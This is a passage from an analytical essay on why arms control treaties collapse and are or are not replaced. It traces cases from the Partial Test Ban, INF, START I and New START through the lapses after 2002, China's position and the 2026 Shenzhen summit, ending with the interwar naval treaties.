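| United States drops SALT II, May 1986 | START I, July 1991 | 62 | Added warhead limits and inspections | Rebuilt |
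| Russia drops START II, June 2002 | SORT, May 2002 | None | Lower warhead cap, no verification | No collapse, as START II never took effect |
| START I expires, December 2009 | New START, April 2010 | 4 | Lower warhead cap, simpler rules | Rebuilt |

In each case the core of the later agreement was available before the breakdown. The United States first suggested a partial test ban in 1959. President Reagan proposed scrapping intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and set his main goals for START in 1982, and START I was the model for New START. The delays therefore had little to do with a shortage of ideas. To explain why governments accepted terms they had earlier refused, historians have pointed to fear, new leaders, cost and better verification.

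### The test moratorium and the Partial Test Ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and public alarm about radioactive fallout grew. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to monitor a test ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same, and talks on a permanent ban opened that October. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) follows the negotiations through declassified American records.

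The moratorium consisted only of parallel promises, and both sides faced military pressure to end it. Hopes of a treaty at the Paris summit of May 1960 disappeared when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests. Its delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, later said that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that the Soviet Union could not let it keep the lead, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy ordered underground tests six days after the announcement. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

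Talks on a complete ban continued, but the two sides could not agree on how to police underground tests. Distant instruments can record the tremor from an underground explosion but cannot always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It first asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. It later treated eight to ten as sufficient, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, usually offered three. He withdrew the offer in late 1961, then offered two or three again in December 1962.

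A misunderstanding made things worse. After the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, the Soviets believed the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

At their closest, the two sides were only about two inspection visits a year apart, and they could probably have compromised if the number had been the only problem. But Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this difficulty, and fewer visits do not remove it, because even one can expose a weakness.

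Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil, because states can detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, for example by sampling the air for debris. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* makes the same point. When the final talks opened on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out inspections, and the negotiators turned to a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. They worked from an American and British draft of August 1962. The United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions, and the Soviet Union accepted a clause allowing withdrawal. The parties initialled the treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August.

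The treaty only partly rebuilt the regime, because the moratorium had also covered underground tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on conditions that included continued testing, and underground explosions became routine. Some of them leaked, including an American test in 1970 that sent a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet high. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" between the two governments to avoid public criticism over such possible breaches of the treaty.

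Fear after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual explanation for the treaty's timing. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote of a need for progress on arms control as the crisis ended. But fear did not settle the inspection dispute, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. China may have mattered too. Moscow and Beijing were quarrelling openly, and the American envoy, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. Yet Khrushchev did not respond when Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme.

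Most likely, the missile crisis made both leaders want an agreement, and the narrower ban was one their militaries could tolerate. Both countries had also just finished a large series of tests, so halting atmospheric tests was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been in 1961. Better verification does little to explain the timing, since the Geneva scientists had already shown in 1958 that monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests.

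### The missile talks and the INF Treaty

In 1979 NATO responded to the Soviet SS-20 missile by deciding to station new American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. Two years later Reagan proposed the "zero option," under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused and walked out of the Geneva talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. Although this was a failed negotiation rather than the collapse of a regime, it still bears on whether rivals can return to cooperation after a breakdown.

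Talks resumed in March 1985, and Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) estimates that these made up only 3 to 4 per cent of existing nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from aircraft and ships, and it let both sides keep the warheads. Moscow had dropped its demand to count British and French weapons. In effect, it accepted Reagan's 1981 offer and then went further.

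One explanation is American strength. The first President Bush summed it up in 1992 as "peace through strength". The new missiles did worry Moscow. A Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in less than 15 minutes, and Gorbachev called these missiles "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet generals supported the treaty mainly because it removed them. But the deployment did not bring concessions at first. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired, and until 1985 Moscow prepared for a long confrontation instead of making new proposals. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Gorbachev, Dobrynin and another adviser all denied being overawed by American power. Their denials are only partly convincing, since few leaders would admit to having been intimidated.

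The evidence for the new leader's role is better. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, show that Soviet military planners had concluded by the mid-1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would make their planned advance impossible. Communist Party doctrine required victory, so the conclusion stayed within the General Staff until Gorbachev took office in March 1985. He wanted to end the arms race, which he considered dangerous and ruinous for the Soviet economy.

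Even then the two sides needed almost three years. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Gorbachev tied an INF deal to limits on long-range weapons and on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile defence. The United States refused the package. On 25 February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to negotiate INF separately. Yakovlev argued mainly that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and that a major treaty before he left office would require a bold move soon. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, agreed the next day. By then Soviet scientists had also persuaded Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work, so he was giving up less than he would have a year earlier.

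In April 1987 Gorbachev overrode his own military and agreed to include the Oka, a new missile whose tested range of only 400 kilometres was below the treaty's threshold. He and his foreign minister left their chief military negotiator, Marshal Akhromeyev, out of the part of the meeting where they made the concession. Critics later called it a gift to the Americans. Documents from October 1987 suggest the concession was smaller than it seemed, because Soviet officials knew that a version of the missile could fly 600 kilometres and proposed not to tell the United States.

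The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections to verify compliance, but in March 1987 it accepted the principle of inspection at any time and place, which went further than the United States was then willing to go. The change was political; no new instrument had made inspection safer. According to Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador, the offer became a symbol of growing trust. Gassert and colleagues also stress trust between the two leaders, but add that it would not have emerged if it had not served both sides' interests.

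The American missiles were in place from 1983, but Soviet policy changed only after 1985. This suggests that the missiles gave Moscow something to gain from a deal, and that the change of leader explains why it pursued one. Cost is a weaker explanation because the treaty covered such a small share of the arsenals.

### SALT II, satellites and START I

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It capped launchers for long-range weapons and relied for verification on "national technical means", meaning satellites and other sensors that a state can use without entering the other's territory. Satellites had made the first SALT agreements possible, but they also restricted what a treaty could limit, because they could photograph a missile silo without showing how many warheads were on the missile inside. Both countries could therefore add warheads while respecting the cap. By Reagan's count,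 Soviet ballistic missile warheads rose from about 7,000 to over 9,000 after the signing.

The Senate never approved SALT II. Carter asked it to delay in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but each government said it would observe the limits as long as the other did. This arrangement, a rare example of a regime working without a treaty in force, lasted about six years, until Reagan ended it on 27 May 1986. In his announcement (Reagan Library, 1986), he accused the Soviet Union of deploying a forbidden second new type of missile, the SS-25, and of encrypting the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, which made the limits harder to verify. He added that SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it.

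START I came 62 months after this announcement, or about 56 months after late 1986, when the United States planned to exceed the limits by fitting cruise missiles to its 131st B-52 bomber. Reagan kept some restraint by promising not to deploy more strategic ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union.

Talks on START I began in May 1982, before SALT II was lost, so the treaty was not a response to that loss. The talks stopped for more than a year after the Soviet walkout of 1983, and Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July 1991. It kept SALT's basic method of capping delivery vehicles, limiting each side to 1,600, and added a cap of 6,000 warheads. The Soviet Union had to cut its heaviest land-based missiles from 308 to 154. The treaty also reused a minor SALT II rule, which counted air-launched cruise missiles if they could fly more than 600 kilometres.

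The treaty needed new rules for counting warheads. It assigned a number to each type of missile or bomber, which could be well below what the weapon could carry. An American bomber with cruise missiles usually counted as 10 warheads, although a B-52 could carry 20. A Soviet analysis estimated that under the cap of 6,000 the United States could deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400.

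Mobile missiles posed a different problem, because they could move between satellite photographs. The United States at first wanted to ban them. The compromise confined them to areas of five square kilometres, with no more than ten missiles in each, and required notice before they dispersed. This made the missiles easier to count, but also easier to target.

*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) disputes the common scholarly view that START I came from a shared idea of stability. It compares the two sides' 1985 positions on five main issues with the treaty and finds that the United States won three, the Soviet Union won one (mobile missiles), and the fifth was a compromise that favoured the United States. Gorbachev knew the bargain was lopsided, and complained to the American secretary of state that "American concessions are just sunflower seeds."

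He accepted it largely because of cost. He told the Politburo in 1987 that if the Soviet Union matched the Americans rifle for rifle, it could forget about building socialism. He also thought that small advantages meant little when each side could destroy the other. Some Soviet officials had a military reason to agree, since they considered their heavy missiles vulnerable and wanted a more balanced force.

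Budget pressure also mattered in Washington. In February 1990, two leading senators told Bush that Congress would not keep funding several new weapons without a major arms control breakthrough, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its START I documents. The following year, with the Soviet economy in steep decline, Bush told his staff to finish the treaty quickly.

Fear explains START I poorly. The Pakistani think tank CISS traces the treaty to the nuclear scare of 1983, but almost eight years separate the two, and American goals changed little in between. The treaty's terms fit the realist prediction that a successor will reflect a shift in power. But its reuse of the 600-kilometre rule fits Keohane's claim that old regimes make new ones easier to build, though one rule is weak evidence.

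### START II, SORT and New START

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and eliminated land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia ratified it in 2000 on condition that the United States approve a set of related agreements, including some on missile defence. Congress never voted on the whole package. On 14 June 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

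Three weeks earlier the two countries had already signed a successor, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT, or the Moscow Treaty), which required each to come down to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads by the end of 2012. The cap was lower than START II's, but the treaty was much less detailed. Woolf (2011), in *Nuclear Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, explains that Russia had wanted definitions and counting rules like those in the START treaties. SORT contained neither, and it had no verification system of its own, relying instead on START I's monitoring provisions, which remained in force.

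SORT shows why a signed treaty should not automatically count as a recovery. Its one limit applied only from 31 December 2012, and New START replaced it almost two years before that date, so the United States and Russia were never obliged to meet the limit. They may have agreed quickly partly because the treaty required so little of them.

START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009, which would leave SORT without a means of verification. The United States and Russia began discussing what to do about this in 2006, but Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev did not sign New START until 8 April 2010, four months after the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) records that the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

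New START kept START I's combination of binding limits and inspections. It capped deployed warheads at 1,550 and dropped START I's separate limits on heavy and mobile missiles. It counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of assigning a fixed number to each missile type, as START I had. But it still counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Part of the reduction from SORT's limit of 1,700–2,200 warheads therefore came from this rule.

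The need for verification is a more convincing explanation here than any dramatic change. Both governments had become used to inspecting each other and would lose that information on a known date. This case best fits Keohane's theory, in which states want a regime partly for the information it gives them about one another. Explanations that involve a dramatic change don't work well. There was no recent nuclear crisis, and although new presidents took office in both countries before the signing and may have made agreement easier, talks had started under their predecessors.

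It is also the easiest of the four cases, because the treaty lapsed on schedule, neither side had broken it, and negotiations were already under way. In that respect it resembles the planned reorganisations that raise the success rate for international organisations. Even so, signing New START did not restore inspections. Neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces for 14 months, until New START entered into force on 5 February 2011.

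## Why have the nuclear treaties abandoned since 2002 not been replaced?

Up to 2010, the longest wait for a successor to a nuclear agreement was 62 months. Since 2002, six agreements in which the United States or Russia was pivotal have ended, and five of them have been gone for longer than that. Two of the six covered conventional forces and observation flights in Europe, not nuclear weapons, but the same rivals gave them up in the same period.

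| Agreement | When its main rules stopped binding | What happened | Years without a successor, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | June 2002 | United States withdrew | 24.5 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | December 2007 | Russia suspended it, then left in 2023 | 19.0 |
| Iran nuclear deal | May 2018 | United States left; Iran broke the limits from 2019 | 8.6 |
| INF Treaty | August 2019 | United States withdrew | 7.3 |
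| Open Skies Treaty | November 2020 | United States withdrew; Russia followed in 2021 | 6.0 |
| New START | February 2026 | Expired | 0.8 |

### Missile defence and conventional forces

The ABM Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend only two areas, later one, against long-range missiles, so that neither could hope to strike first and shoot down the missiles fired in return. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. He said the treaty stopped the United States from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue states", and he did not accuse Russia of cheating. The country began installing interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004.

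The United States faced few consequences for leaving the ABM Treaty. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and he signed SORT five months later. Russia has wanted limits on missile defence ever since, but it has had nothing to offer that would persuade an American president to accept them. The most it obtained in New START was a sentence in the preamble linking offensive and defensive weapons.

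The CFE Treaty of 1990 capped the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. The Pact dissolved the next year, and some of its members later joined NATO, so caps for two blocs stopped making sense. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version with national limits. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified it, because NATO members insisted that Russia first withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007, complaining about the delay and American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. It withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members suspended their participation the same day.

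In the earlier nuclear cases, the core of the later agreement existed before the breakdown. Here the whole successor was already written and signed, so having the terms ready is evidently not enough to produce a replacement.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed for 15 years to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a weapon, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the other parties (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union) lifted sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles.

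The other parties stayed in the agreement, and Iran did too for a year. But American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so the Europeans could not deliver the benefits Iran had bargained for. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by April 2021.

Talks on reviving the deal opened in Vienna that month and nearly succeeded in 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later US president would leave again, which President Biden could not give. It also wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Trump's second administration held five rounds of talks in 2025, but Israel attacked Iran on 13 June and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later.

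That August, Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause that allowed any party to bring back UN sanctions without a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, though Iran, Russia and China call the step invalid. They did not restore the limits on Iran's nuclear programme. War followed, and the Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, that attacks had repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for the region's oil.

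### Intermediate-range missiles and observation flights

The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a land-based cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and made counter-accusations, mainly about American launchers in Romania. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a missile with a banned range 16 days later. China's large force of such missiles was another motive, since the treaty barred the United States from having any on land.

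Putin then proposed that both sides refrain from deploying the missiles, and NATO dismissed the offer, saying Russia had already deployed them. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and dropped its promise of restraint in 2025. In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, the American under secretary of state for arms control said that American missiles of this range were "near deployment" (DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). Both countries are acquiring the weapons that a new treaty would have to remove.

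Open Skies, signed in 1992, allows members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and the Biden administration declined to rejoin. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get a promise that the remaining members would not share their photographs with Washington. The treaty is still in force among 32 states, but they can no longer use it to fly over Russia, which was its main purpose for most of them.

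### How New START ended

New START weakened for years before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them. In February 2023, after Ukrainian drones reached a Russian air base for long-range bombers, Putin accused NATO of trying to attack Russia's nuclear facilities and suspended the treaty. Russian officials then promised to keep to its numerical limits but drop the rest (The Moscow Times, 2025). The following month Russia stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*).

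On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (Liang, 2025) reports fairly loose conditions. Putin did not ask for a signed agreement or even an announcement, but he said the arrangement would fail if the United States upset the balance, and gave interceptors in space as an example. The Trump administration planned such interceptors as part of its Golden Dome missile defence system.

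Trump called the offer a "good idea" but never formally answered it. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) reports that on 4 February 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said true arms control was impossible without China. New START expired the next day. Trump wrote that nuclear experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending New START, whose terms did not allow another extension.

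DiNanno set out the American reasons on 6 February. He said that China was building up without limits and that Russia had thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons that New START did not cover. He added that Russia had tested two new systems outside the treaty, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo. He called the treaty's expiry "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint".

These are good reasons to want a broader treaty, but weaker reasons to refuse a one-year cap while negotiating one, unless the United States expected to exceed the cap within the year. DiNanno said the United States could put stored warheads back on its missiles. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia might win a race to do so (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The administration was also inconsistent about China, since Trump had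 said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone.

The offer also had a defect. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, point out that Putin was proposing the treaty's numerical limits without its definitions or inspections. American missile submarines, for example, have 24 launch tubes each, and the navy disabled four on each submarine to comply with New START. Lewis thinks the navy could fairly easily reverse this, restoring 56 tubes across 14 submarines, and without inspections Russia would not know. Each side would have had to take the other's word about changes of this size.

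Some informal restraint may have survived. American and Russian envoys in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed keeping to the limits for six months, a period that would have ended in August. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 5 February, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) declared both parties free to choose their next steps, but on 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Such a promise does not rebuild the regime, because either side can drop it without notice and neither can check that the other is keeping it.

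### China's refusal and the Shenzhen declaration

Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026) reported that American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva in late February. China formally rejected three-way disarmament talks the same week. Its spokeswoman said that China's forces were "not in the same league" as those of the United States and Russia, according to Yeni Şafak's *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks* (2026).

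Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production, while the Associated Press puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. China therefore holds that the other two countries must make deep cuts first. DiNanno expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

An equal cap for the United States, Russia and China would leave the United States facing two rivals whose combined forces were twice its own. A cap that preserved today's proportions would require China to formally accept a smaller arsenal while it is catching up. Neither cap is obviously acceptable to all three. China also loses little by waiting, and in Fearon's model, bargaining takes longer when a party loses little from delay.

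On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration sets no weapons limits or timetable. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

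It is mildly encouraging that Xi did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump said that morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which suggests that the demand still stands. Beijing and Washington last held formal nuclear talks in November 2023, and Beijing let them lapse over American arms sales to Taiwan.

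Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, is unimpressed. He points out in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022 that also mentioned disarmament. Since 2010 the five have held an occasional nuclear dialogue, the P5 process, without tangible results. They met again in New York in early October, but none has said publicly what they discussed.

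Reagan and Gorbachev first used the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the INF Treaty followed two years later. The Shenzhen summit gave less reason to expect a treaty, because in 1985 the two sides were already negotiating in Geneva and had made detailed proposals. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, although the meeting might bring a detailed look at the subject closer (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)). Kimball's December article reports no negotiations in any format.

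### Were these obstacles new?

Washington and Moscow have reached agreements before despite versions of each problem that governments and analysts usually blame for the lack of replacement treaties: China's build-up, cheating, missile defence, the war in Ukraine and American politics.

| Obstacle | Endings it may help explain | Earlier agreement reached despite it |
|---|---|---|
| A third power with a smaller arsenal | INF, New START | INF Treaty, without Britain, France or China |
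| Alleged cheating | INF, Open Skies, New START | START I, after American charges about SALT II |
| Missile defence | ABM, CFE, New START | INF Treaty, despite Reagan's SDI |
| A war involving one side | New START | INF Treaty, during the Soviet war in Afghanistan |
| American treaty politics | ABM, Iran deal, INF, Open Skies, New START | START I, after the Senate never approved SALT II |

American officials stress China's nuclear build-up more than any other reason, and DiNanno called it the crux of the problem. But the build-up cannot explain the treaty losses of 2002 and 2007. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with British and French weapons until Gorbachev, who cared little about small advantages, stopped insisting on counting them. Today's American officials do not reason that way. China's arsenal is also growing much faster than the British and French arsenals were, so the obstacle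 is larger this time, but its importance still depends on how a government thinks about deterrence.

Cheating is a poor predictor of whether a treaty will end. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived until 2002, when the United States withdrew without alleging a breach. Iran was complying with the nuclear deal when the United States left it. In the INF dispute, unlike the Krasnoyarsk case, Russia never admitted a violation, so the two sides had no acknowledged breach to repair.

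New accusations could still hinder talks. The United States says China secretly tested a nuclear device in June 2020. In September 2026, American officials disclosed quiet talks with Beijing about the issue. CNN reported that the two countries had discussed visits to each other's sites, though Chinese officials deny proposing any. In October, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave a public presentation in New York that several diplomats found confrontational, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

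Missile defence probably matters more now than it did in the 1980s. When Gorbachev gave up his demand for limits on SDI, the ABM Treaty still protected him, but Putin has no such protection. Russia abandoned START II the day after the ABM Treaty ended, cited missile defence when it explained its suspension of New START, and made restraint on space-based interceptors a condition of its 2025 offer. The end of the ABM Treaty has made later agreements harder to reach.

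The war in Ukraine is a good explanation for why New START has not been replaced, but it hardly explains the other cases, because those treaties' main rules had stopped binding before 2022. The United States broke off its nuclear dialogue with Russia after the invasion, and Trump at one point said that arms talks might have to wait until the war ended. In June 2026 Ryabkov made a full dialogue conditional on a change in American policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). But a war can delay an agreement for years without ruling one out. The United States signed the INF Treaty while it was arming the Afghans who were fighting Soviet troops, and it signed New START less than two years after Russia's war with Georgia.

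The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. Joining requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, but in practice a president can withdraw alone. Senate support for nuclear arms treaties has also narrowed. START I passed by 93 votes to 6 in 1992, and New START passed by 71 to 26 in 2010. No president has sent the Senate a nuclear arms treaty since. President Obama did not submit the Iran deal to the Senate, where it would have failed, and this made it easier for Trump to abandon. In later talks in Vienna, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again, which the American system could not provide.

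But rules about leaving do not explain why a president wants to leave. In four of the six cases the United States left first, each time because it wanted to do something the agreement prevented, such as building interceptors, stationing intermediate-range missiles on land or putting pressure on Iran. In prisoner's dilemma terms, it had come to do better without limits than with them, or its leaders believed so. The breakdowns of the 1980s ended when a government that had resisted the terms, usually the Soviet one, decided that the competition was too great a burden. Neither Washington nor Moscow has yet decided this about missile defence or intermediate-range missiles. New START is less settled, because Russia was still willing to keep its limits and the United States says it wants a successor.

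### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty outlived an exit

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of this in 1993. In 2005 it promised in talks with five other governments to return to the treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the talks later broke down. DiNanno complained in 2026 that Russia regards the North Korean programme as a "closed issue".

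North Korea's exit was a serious failure, but the treaty continued to bind about 190 states. Most members forgo nuclear weapons because their neighbours and rivals do too, and North Korea's bomb did not change that for countries in Africa or Latin America. South Korea and Japan had far more reason to reconsider, but they stayed, relying on the American promise to defend them instead of building their own weapons.

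A treaty between two rivals has no other members to sustain it if one leaves. Once the United States had left the INF Treaty, Russia would have gained nothing from restraint. A large membership does not by itself prevent this. The CFE Treaty had 30 members, but its limits no longer served their purpose once Russia stopped observing them.

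## What happened to limits on warships, poison gas, air war and technology exports?

Most of the nuclear agreements involved the same two rivals. Four older regimes had different members and limited different things, and their outcomes varied more.

| Regime | Main rule stopped binding | Successor | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on battle fleets | December 1936 | London treaty, March 1936, without Japan | None at first, but no successor since 1939 | Partly rebuilt, then lost |
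| Ban on poison gas in war | April 1915 | Geneva Protocol, June 1925 | 122 months | Rebuilt |
| Ban on bombing from balloons | September 1905 | Second declaration, October 1907 | 25 months | Partly rebuilt, on paper |
| Western embargo on the Soviet bloc | March 1994 | Wassenaar Arrangement, July 1996 | 27 months | Partly rebuilt |

### Warships

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all planned battleships they could hardly afford. On 6 February 1922, at a conference in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy to cap the tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. The caps below come from the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924).

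| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships to a ratio of 5:5:3. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start a new one for ten years. The three countries also promised not to fortify many of their Pacific islands any further. The treaty had no inspectors, so each country told the others when it began a replacement ship and how large it would be.

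Japan's navy had considered 70 per cent of the American tonnage its minimum, but it accepted 60 per cent because, as naval leaders in Tokyo told their delegate, Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically". *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow 2022) reports this exchange and shows that the navy minister had already given up on Japan's planned fleet for lack of money. It concludes that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. That fits 1922 well, since all three navies expected budget cuts or a race they would lose.

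The competition then moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the caps to smaller warships. Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start, and on 29 December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and negotiate a fairer treaty. He added that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none of them agreed to. Hull (1934) replied for the United States in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, arguing that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security but not equal armaments.

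At a new conference in London, Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the same cap for every navy. The United States rejected it on 15 January 1936, and Japan walked out. Davis argued in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that equal navies would give superiority to countries whose location makes them easier to defend. "It is not possible to change geography," he added. He offered proportional cuts for everyone instead. His argument closely resembles one in today's dispute over whether China should accept a smaller nuclear arsenal than its rivals.

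Fearon's bargaining model assumes that both sides prefer either deal to none, which was probably not true of the naval powers. Japan seems to have preferred no treaty to the old ratio. The United States preferred no treaty to parity, which would have let Japan dominate the western Pacific a few years after it had seized Manchuria. If so, longer negotiations would not have helped.

On 25 March 1936 the remaining powers, Britain, France and the United States, signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of individual ships but not the size of fleets. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that the lack of fleet limits and the absence of Japan and Italy were regrettable but unavoidable. He thought a more flexible treaty might last longer.

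The 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, was flexible. It limited guns on capital ships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any of the Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1937. If an outsider built a ship above the limits, the members could exceed them too, after notice and three months of consultation. The members also agreed to send one another their building plans every year. They agreed that nothing in the treaty would set a precedent for a future one, which is hard to reconcile with Keohane's view that old rules make new ones easier to write.

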